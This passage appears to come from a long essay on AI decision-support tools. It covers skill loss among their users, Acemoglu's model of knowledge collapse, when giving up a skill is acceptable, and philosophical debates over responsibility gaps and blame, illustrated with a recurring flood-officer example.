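Organisations can lose skills too, as one company discovered by accident. In *Consequences of Discontinuing Knowledge Work Automation*, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2018) studied a Finnish firm with almost 1,000 employees, some of whom did other businesses' accounts. These accountants used conventional software, without AI, to calculate depreciation, the value that assets such as machinery lose each year. Finnish rules let a company record depreciation in its accounts before claiming it for tax, so the accounting and tax figures can differ. The software kept them consistent and filled in the tax forms.

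The accountants had good reason to trust the program, since neither the auditors nor the tax office complained about its reports. They rarely opened the help function that explained its calculations. They also got little out of seminars on changes in tax law, because they knew the vendor would update the program anyway. In 2015, the company decided to replace it with a more general system that left them to do much of this work by hand.

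The accountants could not say exactly what they needed from the new system because they didn't know everything the old program had done. The company left out the function that allocated differences in depreciation, which people had thought was a luxury. Nobody noticed until the balance sheet figures didn't match, and two years of allocations were missing. One accountant had done the work by hand before the program arrived but had forgotten how. Another had never done it without the program, which is an example of never-skilling.

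They recovered by studying the rules, copying the old program's tax form into a spreadsheet and comparing their results with old records. They also wrote manuals, took courses and paid the old program's vendor to help with the hardest cases. The accounting manager saw some benefit in returning to basics, but he thought profit margins were too thin to keep doing the work by hand. Rinta-Kahila (2024) reports that the manager still considered the software highly beneficial and felt that his team had been caught off guard because it had grown complacent.

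After further interviews, Rinta-Kahila, Penttinen and colleagues (2023), in *The Vicious Circles of Skill Erosion*, described the process as a loop. Relying on the program made people complacent, so they paid less attention to what it was doing, to its results and to their own competence. Their skills weakened, which made them rely on it more. The paper compares this kind of loop to drinking coffee to cope with tiredness, which works, so the drinker puts off sleeping properly and then needs more coffee. The program's reliability similarly removed the pressure on the firm to maintain its accountants' knowledge.

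The evidence for this account comes mostly from people's memories. The researchers could find only three employees who had used both systems for this work, and nobody had tested their skills before or after. Some of the disruption came from moving to a less capable system, which would have created extra work even for accountants who had forgotten nothing. The 2018 paper also cites studies of other business software that found no deskilling, or found that workers lost knowledge of the task but gained knowledge of the software. The case is most useful as an example of a loss that workers and managers didn't notice while the results were good.

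### How good advice could reduce shared knowledge

Acemoglu and colleagues extend the concern from a single firm to a whole society. Their paper is purely theoretical, so its conclusions depend on its assumptions.

The first assumption is that good decisions need both general knowledge and knowledge of the particular case. *AI and Collective Knowledge* (2026), a short summary from MIT's Stone Center, which published the paper, gives the example of investing. An investor needs general knowledge of how shares differ from government bonds and particular knowledge of how much risk she can tolerate. In the model, knowledge of the case is worthless without general knowledge.

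Acemoglu and colleagues also assume that people acquire both kinds of knowledge through the same effort. The flood officer who works out her own plan learns about her streets and also something about evacuations that would help other counties. When she decides how much effort to make, she counts the benefit of knowing her streets but ignores her contribution to general knowledge, because it is tiny and mostly helps other people. The AI in the basic model gives advice only about the particular case. General knowledge goes out of date as the world changes, so people have to keep renewing it.

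In slightly simplified notation, a person's payoff is:

A·G(X) + B·G(X)·G(Y) − e^α/α

X is the precision of society's general knowledge, and Y is the precision of what she knows about her own case. G is the chance that an estimate of a given precision is close enough to be useful. A is the value of general knowledge alone, and B is the extra value of having both kinds. The last term is the burden of her effort e, which rises more steeply when α is larger. Effort and AI advice both increase Y, with diminishing returns, so better advice makes extra effort less worthwhile. Effort is also less worthwhile when general knowledge is poor, because G(X) multiplies G(Y).

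This can produce a downward spiral. Better advice leads people to make less effort, and at first each of them is better off. But they also contribute less to general knowledge, so the next generation inherits less of it, gains less from effort and cuts back further. In the flood example, officers in fifty counties would each get a good plan for their own streets, but fewer of them would work out and publish what went wrong in the last flood. Eventually the general guidance they all need would be out of date.

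The outcome depends on the elasticity of effort, which is how strongly people adjust their effort when its reward changes. At an elasticity of 4, a 10 per cent fall in the reward cuts effort by about 34 per cent. If the elasticity is below 4, more accurate AI reduces general knowledge, but society doesn't get stuck with none. If it is above 4, a society that starts with enough general knowledge can keep a high level, while one that starts with too little loses all of it. More accurate AI raises the starting level needed, and beyond a certain accuracy every society loses all its general knowledge, which Acemoglu and colleagues call "knowledge collapse". In both cases, AI that is accurate enough leaves people worse off in the long run than less accurate AI would.

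The threshold of 4 comes from the model's particular formulas and should not be treated as a fact about the world. When general knowledge is scarce, the amount that goes out of date in each period is proportional to X². The reward for effort is proportional to the square root of X, so effort is proportional to X raised to half the elasticity. If the elasticity is above 4, that power is greater than 2, so as X falls, effort shrinks faster than the losses it has to replace. Acemoglu and colleagues show that the threshold changes if people can partly separate learning about their own case from adding to general knowledge.

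In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, pooling people's general knowledge more effectively always helps. They also propose a more controversial remedy, in which a regulator makes AI advice less accurate so that people keep learning. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* (2026) calls reducing accuracy politically infeasible. It also objects that nobody has measured the elasticity on which collapse depends, and that the model assumes AI can't produce general knowledge. Acemoglu and colleagues partly answer the last objection with an extension in which AI does produce some. General knowledge then never falls to zero, but more accurate advice still reduces it as long as AI can't fully replace what people contribute.

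Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, objects that the model's generations are identical and never overlap, and argues that changing this would alter the results about collapse. Real officers overlap with their deputies and can teach them, which should slow the decline while the older generation still has the knowledge. But Bainbridge's concern about later generations would return once the teachers had also trained on the software.

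Some evidence fits the first step of the spiral. *The tragedy of the cognitive commons* cites a 25 per cent fall in public knowledge sharing on Stack Overflow, a website where programmers answer one another's questions. Acemoglu and colleagues attribute the decline there to people asking AI tools instead. But fewer posts do not necessarily mean less knowledge, because many of the missing questions may already have had good answers.

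### Evidence that would refute this view

The view that decision-support tools weaken the skills they depend on is hard to refute by ordinary observation. Its proponents already expect better results while the tool is on, so those results don't count against it. A long period without accidents is only weak evidence against it, because a loss of skill can stay hidden while the tool works. Proponents therefore need to specify tests that the view could fail.

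One test would be to compare people who have used a tool for years with similar people who haven't, on the same cases and with the tool off. The cases would have to include rare and difficult ones, because Bainbridge's argument is about those. If the long-term users did just as well, losing practice would matter much less than she thought. Testing the claim about junior work would mean comparing beginners who trained with the tool to beginners who trained without it. For organisations, Rinta-Kahila and colleagues suggest comparing similar firms that all used the same software, some of which later stopped.

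Testing the Acemoglu model would require evidence about whole communities. An elasticity below its threshold would rule out the trap at zero general knowledge but not a gradual decline. It would damage the argument more if communities with accurate AI advice kept producing as much reliable general knowledge as before, whether people or machines produced it.

Medical researchers have begun to test individuals' skills, as have experimenters who withdraw AI help partway through a task. Researchers who develop AI have shown less interest. In *Brainrot*, Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026) searched the titles and abstracts of papers from leading AI conferences between 2022 and 2025 and found none on deskilling. A keyword search can miss papers that use other words, but those conferences published about 18,000 papers in 2025 alone.

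## The case that some skills can be given up

Some people accept that users of AI tools will lose skills but deny that this is usually bad. In *The Age of De-Skilling*, the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah (2025) argues that what matters is how people who use AI compare with people who don't. If counties with planning tools evacuate people more safely than counties without them, it may not matter much that the officers using the tools have become worse at planning by hand.

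### When a loss is worth it

Appiah's main medical example is the Polish colonoscopy study, in which doctors' unaided detection of precancerous growths fell by six percentage points. But another study pooling data from 24,000 patients found that AI assistance raised detection by roughly 20 per cent. Appiah argues that if doctors and AI together save lives, doctors would be irresponsible to insist on working alone out of pride.

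To compare the two figures, we need to put them in the same units. Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) report in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* that the doctors' unaided rate fell from 28.4 to 22.4 per cent of procedures. A 20 per cent improvement would raise 28.4 per cent to about 34 per cent. Suppose a doctor's rate is 34 per cent with the AI and 22.4 per cent without it, and would have stayed at 28.4 per cent if she had never used it. She then finds more growths overall if she has the AI for slightly more than half of her procedures.

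This illustration is rough because the figures come from different studies and both are disputed. The patients seen before and after the AI was introduced differed in ways that affect detection, and one randomised trial found no benefit from this type of AI. Averages can also mislead. A flood officer who has her tool for 95 per cent of floods might still lose more than she gains by giving up the skill if the other 5 per cent are the worst floods.

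People have often traded away skills. The economist Autor (2024) lists typesetting and spell-checking among the kinds of expertise that commanded a premium before technology automated them or made them obsolete. Software engineers and oncologists, meanwhile, do work that did not exist until certain innovations created a need for it. Appiah describes pulp mills in the 1980s where operators had judged the pulp by touch until computers took over. Some operators then had time to anticipate problems, and one said that just thinking had become part of his job. Another compared the new work to riding a powerful horse while somebody behind him held the reins. The mills became faster, cleaner and safer, but that operator had lost a skill and some control over his work.

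Some physicians expect a similar change in medicine. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) predict that as AI takes over routine tasks, doctors will spend more time on complex procedures, on patients and on checking the AI. They consider deskilling a legitimate worry only once a task is fully automatic. This is hard to reconcile with the Polish result, since those doctors were still doing the colonoscopies themselves. The 2026 article is expert opinion, the weakest grade of evidence in medicine.

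A doctor can't simply swap the old skill for checking the tool's output, which Oettl and colleagues say demands deep medical knowledge. They consider never-skilling a greater long-term threat to medical education than deskilling, for much the same reason. Appiah describes an experiment in which people and an AI program together did better than either alone at sorting pictures of similar birds, a task people did well. People were bad at spotting fake hotel reviews, and on that task they overruled the program too often and made the results worse. Losing a skill can therefore worsen a person's results even with the tool, which the colonoscopy arithmetic above leaves out.

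### What happened with calculators and computers

Psychologists call the use of outside aids to reduce mental work "cognitive offloading". Cash, Kelly and colleagues (2026) note that people usually welcome the help but often worry that it will damage their minds. Calculators are the best-studied case. Hembree and Dessart combined 79 classroom studies in 1986, and Ellington combined 54 in 2003. Margondai and colleagues report that both analyses found that calculators improved pupils' operational and problem-solving skills. Hembree and Dessart found an exception in the fourth grade, when American pupils are nine or ten and still learning basic arithmetic.

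*Effects of Hand-Held Calculators on Precollege Students in Mathematics Classes* (Ellington, 2000), an earlier version of the second analysis, separates tests that allowed calculators from tests that did not. Pupils of every age and ability improved on tests that allowed calculators. On tests without them, low-ability pupils and average high-school pupils still got better at pencil-and-paper work, and the other groups neither gained nor lost. Problem solving improved at all ages.

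The benefit for plain computation depended heavily on whether pupils could use calculators in the test. *Computation Skills, Calculators, and Achievement Gaps* (Loveless, 2004) reports an average effect of 0.43 standard deviations in 13 studies that allowed them. That would put the average pupil in the calculator group ahead of about two thirds of the comparison group. In 15 studies that did not allow them, the effect was 0.03, statistically indistinguishable from zero. These results are evidence against the fear that calculators would ruin arithmetic, but weak support for the idea that they improve it.

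There are several reasons to be careful about applying this to the flood office:

- The pupils were still learning arithmetic. According to Loveless, the studies compared groups that had followed the same mathematics curriculum, so calculators were an addition to the lessons. A county that buys a planning tool may stop planning by hand altogether.
- Few of the studies covered the youngest children. Under a fifth of those in Ellington's later analysis included pupils in the fourth grade or below, and she advised restricting calculators at that age to experiments and developing concepts.
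- We know little about how long the skills lasted. Ellington found too few data to draw conclusions about whether pupils retained them, or to analyse whether they could transfer them to other problems.

What schools teach probably matters more than whether pupils own a calculator. The share of fractions questions that American 17-year-olds answered correctly without a calculator fell from 76 to 56 per cent in the 1990s, after an influential association of mathematics teachers recommended less pencil-and-paper computation. Loveless's figures can't show that calculators caused the fall, because schools were also changing their teaching. The Nuffield Foundation's *New review of evidence of what works in maths teaching* summarises a later review, which recommends that secondary pupils use calculators often enough to learn when not to use them.

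The largest body of evidence on adults is a 2025 meta-analysis by Benge and Scullin, which covered 57 studies and more than 400,000 older people. Margondai and colleagues report that those who used technology had a substantially lower risk of cognitive impairment. This contradicts the "digital dementia" theory that relying on devices causes mental decline. However, people whose memory is failing may stop using computers, which would produce the same pattern even if using them had no benefit. The result also concerns general impairment, and an officer could stay mentally healthy into her eighties but forget how to schedule buses. Studies of narrower skills are less reassuring. One found that habitual users of satellite navigation had worse spatial memory and a steeper decline over three years.

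The biggest difference between calculators and AI planning tools may be which part of the work they do. An officer who uses a calculator to divide 1,100 evacuees by 48 seats still has to know that this is the calculation she needs. A planning tool works out that she needs buses, how many and where to send them, and then writes the explanation. Margondai and colleagues suggest that generative AI might break with the earlier pattern because it takes over the composition of thought, whereas older tools took over storage and calculation. They call this a hypothesis with early and limited support. If it is right, we can learn little about planning tools from the calculator studies, because the pupils kept practising the part of the task that the officer would give up.

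### Three conditions for letting a skill go

When a case calls for a skill the officer no longer practises, the tool may be unavailable, wrong or right. Each possibility sets a condition that the exchange of skill for tool has to meet.

If everyone gives up a skill, nobody can do the job without the tool, so the tool has to be dependably available, especially when the skill would matter most. Not everybody needs to keep the skill as a reserve. Appiah's example is the US Naval Academy, which brought back basic training in navigating by the stars because it feared that an enemy could jam satellite signals. Most sailors will never use a sextant at sea, but a fleet may need only a few who can. Counties could share a few expert planners in the same way, but a storm that floods one county often floods its neighbours too, so they would all need the planners on the same night.

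The second condition is that people can catch the tool's errors without the skill they have given up, for example by using a second instrument, asking a colleague or doing a rough check. If an officer can recognise a bad plan only by knowing how to make a good one, the officer has to keep planning. Reviewers who are able to catch errors may still miss them in practice.

The last condition for giving up a skill is that exercising it has no value of its own. Even if the tool is always available and correct, people may lose something by no longer doing the work themselves. Appiah thinks judgement, imagination and empathy don't meet this condition, because they are part of what makes us human and we keep them by using them daily. *The fundamental skills approach to deskilling* (2026) proposes protecting the skills that make up people's autonomy, alone or together. These include making informed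 decisions over a lifetime, taking part in democratic decisions, and moral thinking.

Mental arithmetic meets the conditions fairly easily. If one calculator fails, the officer has two others. If she mistypes and gets 230 buses for 1,100 people, she needs only a rough sense of numbers to see that something is wrong. She can give up exact long division as long as she can still estimate. Few people think long division is valuable for its own sake. Children should still learn it if the mathematicians Loveless cites are right that written arithmetic prepares pupils for harder topics.

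It is less clear whether people can give up reading flood gauges. The traditional gauge is a marked board in the river that someone reads by eye, and an electronic sensor can take the same reading every few minutes. But a flood can knock out the sensor or its power supply, and a broken sensor may keep sending a normal reading. The county can catch these errors with a second sensor of a different type, a camera on the bridge or a comparison with the gauge upstream. It would also be sensible to keep two or three people who can read the board and know how a level of 14 feet would affect the low road. Hardly anyone would say that the county owes its residents a reading taken by a person, so once these backups are in place, most of the staff can give up the skill.

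Deciding whom to evacuate first in a flood takes two skills. One is estimating how long each building takes to empty and when the water will reach it. A tool can help a great deal with that, and drills can test its estimates. The other is deciding whether a nursing home with 60 residents should go before a street with 200 people, many of them small children. More measurements can't show that the tool's answer to this is wrong, because it depends on how much each consideration should matter. Somebody has to judge that, and many people would object to leaving it to software even if they agreed with the result.

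### Losing moral skill

The philosopher Shannon Vallor gave the best-known reason for the objection in *Moral Deskilling and Upskilling in a New Machine Age* (2015). Drawing on Aristotle, she argues that good character depends on moral skill, which includes seeing what matters in a situation and knowing how to respond. People acquire this skill by repeatedly facing situations that require it. If machines handle those situations, for instance by selecting targets in war or caring for the elderly, people may lose the skill or never develop it.

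Suppose the officer has accepted the tool's order of evacuation for ten years. A family now refuses to leave without a grandfather who is too ill to travel by bus, and the only ambulance is on its way to the hospital. She has to decide quickly what she may ask of the ambulance crew and the waiting patients. On Vallor's account, making the earlier decisions herself would have prepared her for this one, even where she and the tool would have chosen the same order. Charles Ess makes a similar argument and adds a later stage, "no-skilling", in which people no longer get the chance to acquire such virtues.

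One reply is that a tool can leave more room for moral practice. An officer who no longer spends the night scheduling buses has time to speak to the family. Vallor herself thought technology could also improve moral skill, depending on how people design and use it. Practice also doesn't guarantee improvement. If an officer always evacuates her friends' street first and nobody challenges her, she is practising favouritism. A tool that showed her the pattern might make her fairer.

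These replies depend on the officer using the time and the information that way, but a tired officer with a finished list in front of her is likely to use the list. Avigail Ferdman considers it unrealistic to expect people to be "virtuous superheroes" as AI spreads through the places where they live and work.

She may also need her moral skill to use the tool well. Wood and Rebera (2026), in *Practical Judgment, Virtue, and Intuition in the Use of Opaque AI-Enabled Systems*, describe a military system that correctly identifies an enemy soldier as a lawful target but misses a moral reason not to fire. They argue that people can responsibly use systems they don't fully understand if they have good judgement and know enough about what the systems do. This view of AI is more hopeful than Vallor's, but it gives an army or a county just as much reason to keep people in practice.

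### Do people owe one another a human decision?

Vallor focuses on the person who decides, while Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), also considers the person affected by the decision. She argues that when a judge sentences a defendant or a doctor decides on a patient's treatment, respect for the defendant's or patient's dignity requires a human to take responsibility for the judgement, knowing what it will mean for that person's life. In her view, AI can't do this because it lacks self-consciousness and doesn't share human vulnerability. She thinks leaving the judgement to AI therefore fails to respect the person's dignity, even if the AI reaches the same conclusion as human experts.

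Her argument relies on what philosophers call recognition respect, the respect we owe people simply because they are people. A prediction from data is about people who resemble the defendant in certain ways, but she thinks he deserves a judgement about his own case. She considers the objection that giving everyone the same unbiased AI judge would treat them as equals, and answers that it would treat them alike without anyone recognising them as people.

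This recognition may not always justify a worse outcome. If the tool's order of evacuation would save two more lives than the officer's, those two people would probably not complain that no human had weighed their case. Susienka accepts that AI may sometimes be the best option all things considered, and that someone who has suffered from biased officials may prefer it. She wants the public to debate when people should have a right to a human decision, and thinks decisions about liberty, health and relationships are likely candidates.

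Another reply is that decision-support tools already satisfy the demand, because the officer signs the plan. By Susienka's standard, a signature is enough only if the officer has made the judgement her own, and Susienka doubts that people who supervise AI will often overrule it. An officer also can't consider 3,000 residents one by one in a night, with or without software. Susienka sets aside decisions made under that kind of time pressure and concentrates on courts, hospitals and civic life.

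However, the officer and the three towns could work out the order of evacuation before the flood. In January, they could argue about the nursing home and the children, decide which considerations should count most, and explain the decision to the people it puts second. The planning tool would then apply their priorities when the river rose, and the officer would have to decide only the cases they hadn't foreseen.

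## The dispute over whether AI advice leaves nobody responsible

Even if the officer and the towns agree on their priorities in January, an evacuation may go wrong, and the people it harms will want to know who is to blame. Philosophers have argued for more than twenty years about whether AI can leave nobody to blame. Many had self-driving cars or autonomous weapons in mind, so their arguments may not apply to tools that only give advice.

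### Control and knowledge

Philosophers usually set two conditions for blaming someone, as Trystan Goetze explains in *Responsibility and Automated Decision-Making* on the Blog of the APA. The person must have controlled the actions that caused the harm and been in a position to know what she was doing. Lang, Nyholm and Blumenthal-Barby (2023) add in *Responsibility Gaps and Black Box Healthcare AI* that ignorance or lack of control excuses people only if it isn't their own fault. For example, an officer who switched off her phone isn't excused because nobody could reach her. Blame also requires that the person did something wrong.

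Suppose the earlier accident, which injured two bus passengers, had instead happened on the river road, and nobody had known the gauge was faulty. Silt had made it read two feet too low, so the forecasting tool put the chance of water covering the road at 5 per cent. With a correct reading, it would have put the chance at 60 per cent.

| Person | What they controlled | What they could have known | What would make them blameworthy |
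|---|---|---|---|
| Flood officer | Whether buses used the road | That forecasts are sometimes wrong | Ignoring a road crew that phoned to report water |
| County manager | Which tool the county bought, and whether it paid for a second gauge | How often the tool had failed elsewhere | Refusing a cheap backup after engineers recommended one |
| Developer | How the model treats odd readings | That gauges fail, but not which one or when | Leaving out a routine comparison with nearby gauges |
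| Data supplier | Upkeep of the gauge | That silt builds up between inspections | Skipping an inspection |

If nothing in the last column happened, all four people had some control but none did anything wrong. They all knew that such an accident was possible, but none knew that it would happen on this road on Thursday. Much of the dispute is about whether that general knowledge is enough to make someone responsible.

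### Many hands

Now suppose all four were slightly careless. The supplier inspected the gauge a week late, the developer's check for odd readings was crude, the manager put off buying a second gauge until next year, and the officer didn't look at the camera on the road. None of these lapses seems serious enough to account for two injuries. This is the "problem of many hands", which *Four Responsibility Gaps with Artificial Intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) traces to Dennis Thompson's 1980 work on government, where many officials contribute to each decision.

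Philosophers disagree about whether a harm to which many people contributed can leave nobody responsible, or whether the responsible people are only hard to identify. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* (2025), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book, discusses the Herald of Free Enterprise, a ferry that capsized off Zeebrugge in 1987, killing nearly 200 people. A crew member had gone to sleep and left the doors open, nobody had checked them, and the designers had made mistakes. The chapter concludes that several people were responsible and that the difficulty was working out who was responsible for what. An inquiry can make that clearer, but if there is a true responsibility gap, investigators could establish every fact about the accident and still find nobody to blame.

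Santoni de Sio and Mecacci think that large organisations can produce true gaps in responsibility even without AI, because each person may have a good excuse for an outcome that nobody could have predicted or prevented alone. They think AI makes this more likely by involving more people and making the process harder to understand. They and the Cambridge chapter could both be right about different accidents, since all four people are a little to blame if each was slightly careless, but there may be nobody to blame if they were all careful. It isn't clear that blame has to match the size of the harm, even if four small amounts may seem too little for two serious injuries.

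### Machines that learn and act

Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, argued that machines that learn would leave nobody responsible much more often. He started from the claim that people are responsible only for what they can control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives. An ordinary machine's manual gives the user control by describing what the machine will do. Someone who burns down her house while using a candle in the normal way is responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles don't normally explode.

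A machine that keeps learning while people use it changes its own rules, so nobody can write a manual that predicts its behaviour. Some of these machines learn by trial and error, which makes mistakes unavoidable. Matthias imagines a lift that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, so that he misses an important meeting. The manufacturer couldn't have predicted this, even if it could prove that the lift's average performance would improve. Matthias concludes that it would be unjust to blame the manufacturer or the operator for such mistakes. He thinks society can't realistically do without these machines and will therefore have to face this gap in responsibility.

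Matthias accepted that some accidents had always been nobody's fault. If a technician steering a vehicle on Mars by radio loses it in a sandstorm, society doesn't blame anyone and shares the cost. But he worried that learning machines would make such cases much more common.

### What changes when the machine only advises

Matthias defined the responsibility gap for machines that choose a course of action and carry it out without human intervention. The officer's forecasting tool doesn't direct buses, and she could have closed the road, so she had more control than the owner of Matthias's lift. Developers can also stop a model from learning between updates, so they can test the same version the officer will use. That removes the part of the argument that depends on machines changing during use.

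A person who can reject a tool's advice may still lack the knowledge to judge it. Matthias considered having a human expert check each result from a program that looks for lung cancer in biopsy images. He rejected the idea because the program was meant for places without an experienced pathologist, and he thought nobody would need it if an expert were always available. That overlooks experts who use tools to catch things they would otherwise miss. But his other argument, that people can't supervise a machine that has more information than they do, applies to the flood officer. She can always reject a forecast, but if it combines hundreds of readings, she may have little basis for deciding which forecasts to reject.

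Lang and colleagues give the example of a radiologist who thinks a tumour may be malignant, while an AI tool with a better record than his classifies it as benign with high confidence. He may have disagreed with the tool before and been wrong, so he defers to it and doesn't recommend a biopsy. The tumour is malignant, and the patient dies. Without the tool, he would have trusted his own correct judgement.

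The flood officer could face the same choice if she expects from experience that the river road will flood but the tool predicts that it won't. If the tool was right in 17 of their last 20 disagreements, following it is a sensible policy, but it will sometimes lead to harm she would have prevented by trusting herself. Doctors and officials also made blameless mistakes before AI, for instance by following a more experienced colleague. However, they could ask the colleague for reasons, and others could blame the colleague if the reasons were bad. Lang and colleagues think the radiologist keeps his ordinary responsibility for his part in the decision but shouldn't bear all the blame, because he couldn't know where the tool's errors would occur. They also doubt that asking a second doctor will always help, since that doctor may have the same limits as the first.

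### Four kinds of gap

The arguments so far have mostly been about blame. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci argue that there are at least four responsibility gaps, with different causes, and that closing one may leave the others open.

The first is the culpability gap, in which everyone involved in a harm has a legitimate excuse, so nobody deserves blame for it. They worry that people who expect to escape blame will have less reason to be careful, and that victims will be less likely to receive compensation.

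A moral accountability gap arises when people can't explain their actions to one another. For example, a doctor may be unable to explain a diagnosis to a patient because nobody understands how the software distinguished positive cases from negative ones. The gap matters even when nothing has gone wrong. If an officer evacuates a woman's street last and she gets home safely, she may still want to know why her street had to wait.

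Public accountability is officials' duty to explain and justify their conduct to a body, such as a county council, that can question and judge them. Software can weaken this accountability by moving discretion from officials who meet the public to programmers and data analysts, whose work is less visible. Private contractors don't answer to voters and may want to keep their methods secret. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci cite Virginia Eubanks's accounts of American states where contractors' systems for allocating welfare benefits failed and the contractors could not or would not say why.

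Active responsibility is the duty to prevent harm. A gap in it arises when people don't realise they have this duty, or lack the ability or motivation to fulfil it. For example, the developer of a flood-warning tool may assume that the county will watch for broken gauges, while the county assumes that the software will detect them. This gap exists from the day the county installs the tool, even if no flood comes for years.

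When a tool only gives advice, the two accountability gaps are easier to establish than the culpability gap. The officer is available to answer questions, and she clearly made the decision, but she may not be able to explain the forecast behind it. Making the model easier to understand might help her do so, but the passengers' medical bills would still need paying and someone would still have to inspect the gauge.

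### When the nearest person takes the blame

The public may blame someone even when philosophers think nobody deserves it. *Moral Crumple Zones* (Elish, 2019) describes how blame can fall on a human operator who had little control over an automated system. The term compares the operator to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. The operator absorbs the blame, which protects the technological system.

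One of Elish's examples is the partial meltdown at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in 1979. A valve stuck open and cooling water drained away. The control room had no direct indicator of the water level in a crucial tank, so the operators relied on a misleading reading from elsewhere. They thought there was too much water and switched off the emergency pumps. Managers had known for weeks about problems with a clogged pipe but kept the reactor running. Less than two weeks after the accident, the Los Angeles Times attributed it primarily to human error in a front-page headline. The presidential commission described systemic problems at the plant, but also wrote that without human failures the accident would have been minor.

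The operators did make mistakes, but Elish argues that focusing on them obscured the influence of the people who designed the control room, managed the plant and regulated the industry. The flood officer is in a similar position because her signature is on the plan. A reporter can describe her decision in one sentence, whereas the manager's decision to put off buying a gauge happened months earlier and takes longer to explain.

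A moral crumple zone is a case of misplaced responsibility rather than a responsibility gap, because the operator gets blame that other people deserve. Showing that the officer has become one would require comparing the blame each person received with what each person knew and controlled. Finding that the public blamed her unfairly wouldn't prove that somebody else was at fault. Elish notes that blame can fall on operators because complex systems leave gaps in accountability, and Santoni de Sio and Mecacci warn that such gaps may make people look for a scapegoat.

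### The case against a gap

Those who deny that there is a gap argue that Matthias looked for control at the wrong moment. *Moral Responsibility and Autonomous Technologies* gives the example of a driver with epilepsy who has a seizure at the wheel and injures a cyclist. She had no control over the car when it hit him, but she is responsible because she knew she might have a seizure and chose to drive anyway. The chapter argues that a commander who deploys an autonomous weapon is responsible for the same reason. He can't predict which civilian it will kill by mistake, but he knows, or should know, that it may kill civilians.

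If this is right, the flood officer and her manager don't escape responsibility just because they couldn't predict which gauge would fail. They knew that forecasts can be wrong and chose to rely on them. The chapter also gives an example closer to advice, in which a soldier orders a drone to fire based on information it has gathered, but a manufacturing fault has made the information wrong, and he kills the wrong person. The chapter suggests that most people would consider him partly responsible, but less so than if he had used a pistol.

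Daniel Tigard reaches a similar conclusion in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap*. He argues that people already assign responsibility in complicated situations, so technology doesn't create a special gap (as summarised by Bleher and Braun, 2022, in *Diffused responsibility*). For example, we hold pet owners responsible for damage their animals do, even though the owners don't directly control them. Ezio Di Nucci, whom Lang and colleagues discuss, argues that people who delegate a task to AI remain responsible for the outcome. Königs, in *Artificial intelligence and responsibility gaps*, is also more optimistic and challenges those who worry about gaps to defend their position.

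These arguments work best when the person could easily have avoided the risk. The driver with epilepsy could have taken a taxi, but the officer has to make a decision about the road. If the tool is more accurate than she is, ignoring it would expose people to more danger. The principle that people answer for the risks they take would then make her responsible whether or not she follows the tool. That may be acceptable if it means she owes the passengers an explanation, but it is much harder to accept if it means she deserves blame after choosing the safest option available.

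The Cambridge chapter's definition of responsibility makes its conclusion easier to accept. It counts a person as responsible if she is a suitable candidate for praise or punishment, even if it would be right not to punish her. The chapter refutes the claim that lack of control always leaves nobody responsible, but it concedes that there may be nobody responsible if nobody could have foreseen the harm.

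Kiener, in *AI and Responsibility*, goes further and argues that harm caused by AI leaves too many people responsible. He starts with a lorry driver who runs over a child through no fault of his own. It would be callous for the driver to dismiss the accident as bad luck that had nothing to do with him. Kiener thinks the driver owes the child's family an answer because he caused the harm and had a duty to guard against harm of that kind. The driver might answer briefly by acknowledging his part, explaining that he took proper care, and perhaps apologising.

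On this account, the officer, the manager, the developer and the supplier may all owe the passengers an answer. But Kiener means answerability, not blameworthiness, so he doesn't really contradict Matthias about blame. An injured passenger could receive a sincere explanation from all four even if none of them was at fault.

Some philosophers therefore want people to take responsibility for harm they aren't to blame for. Lang and colleagues suggest that hospitals should explain AI-assisted decisions and make amends for harm, and that developers should anticipate errors and prevent them from recurring. Goetze compares developers and users to parents, who apologise for damage their child has done and try to put it right, even if they couldn't have prevented it. Bleher and Braun argue that gaps arise when people badly manage the many possible ways of assigning responsibility. Before the first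 flood, the county and the developer could agree on who will explain decisions, make amends, and anticipate errors and stop them recurring. Whether the law should require this is a separate question.

Others accept that responsibility gaps exist but think society can live with some of them. Simpson and Müller, whose argument Santoni de Sio and Mecacci discuss, point out that bridges sometimes collapse even though everyone took reasonable precautions. They think AI failures without a culprit are acceptable if developers make the risk as low as technology allows and nobody bears an unfair share of it. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci agree that some gaps are acceptable, but object that the argument assumes an agreed standard of reasonable care. Engineers know what reasonable care means for a bridge, but lawyers are still debating what it means for an AI system that many people helped to build and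 whose behaviour nobody can fully predict.

### Danaher's case for welcoming some gaps

John Danaher goes further in *Tragic Choices and the Virtue of Techno-Responsibility Gaps* (2022), arguing that some gaps are good, specifically in tragic choices, where every option requires a serious moral sacrifice. If the officer has one rescue boat and two flooded houses with families on the roofs, she may spend years thinking about the house she didn't choose.

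Danaher describes three ways of coping with such choices. People can persuade themselves that the choice wasn't tragic, delegate it to somebody else, or make it themselves and bear the psychological consequences. He calls the last of these "responsibilisation". All three have benefits and drawbacks, but he thinks machines could reduce the drawbacks of delegation. One plausible reason is that if the officer gives the decision to her deputy, he will suffer in her place, whereas a program with no feelings won't. This advantage depends on accepting the responsibility gap, because delegating gives the officer little relief if the county still blames her for the program's choice.

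Danaher's argument is weaker for tools that only advise. An officer who receives a recommendation still has to decide whether to send the boat to the recommended place, so she can escape the burden of choosing only by treating the recommendation as an order. Susienka's argument that some decisions require a human to take responsibility also counts against Danaher, since the family on the second roof may feel that they were owed a person who would do so.

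Welcoming a responsibility gap could also excuse the wrong people. The officer may have only one boat because the county refused to buy another. It could be humane to spare her the guilt of choosing between the houses, but the officials who set the budget should still have to explain their decision. Danaher claims only that gaps are sometimes welcome, and his argument is most persuasive when the people who made the choice necessary are still held responsible, even if the person who has to choose on the night is not.

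### Disagreements about concepts and about facts

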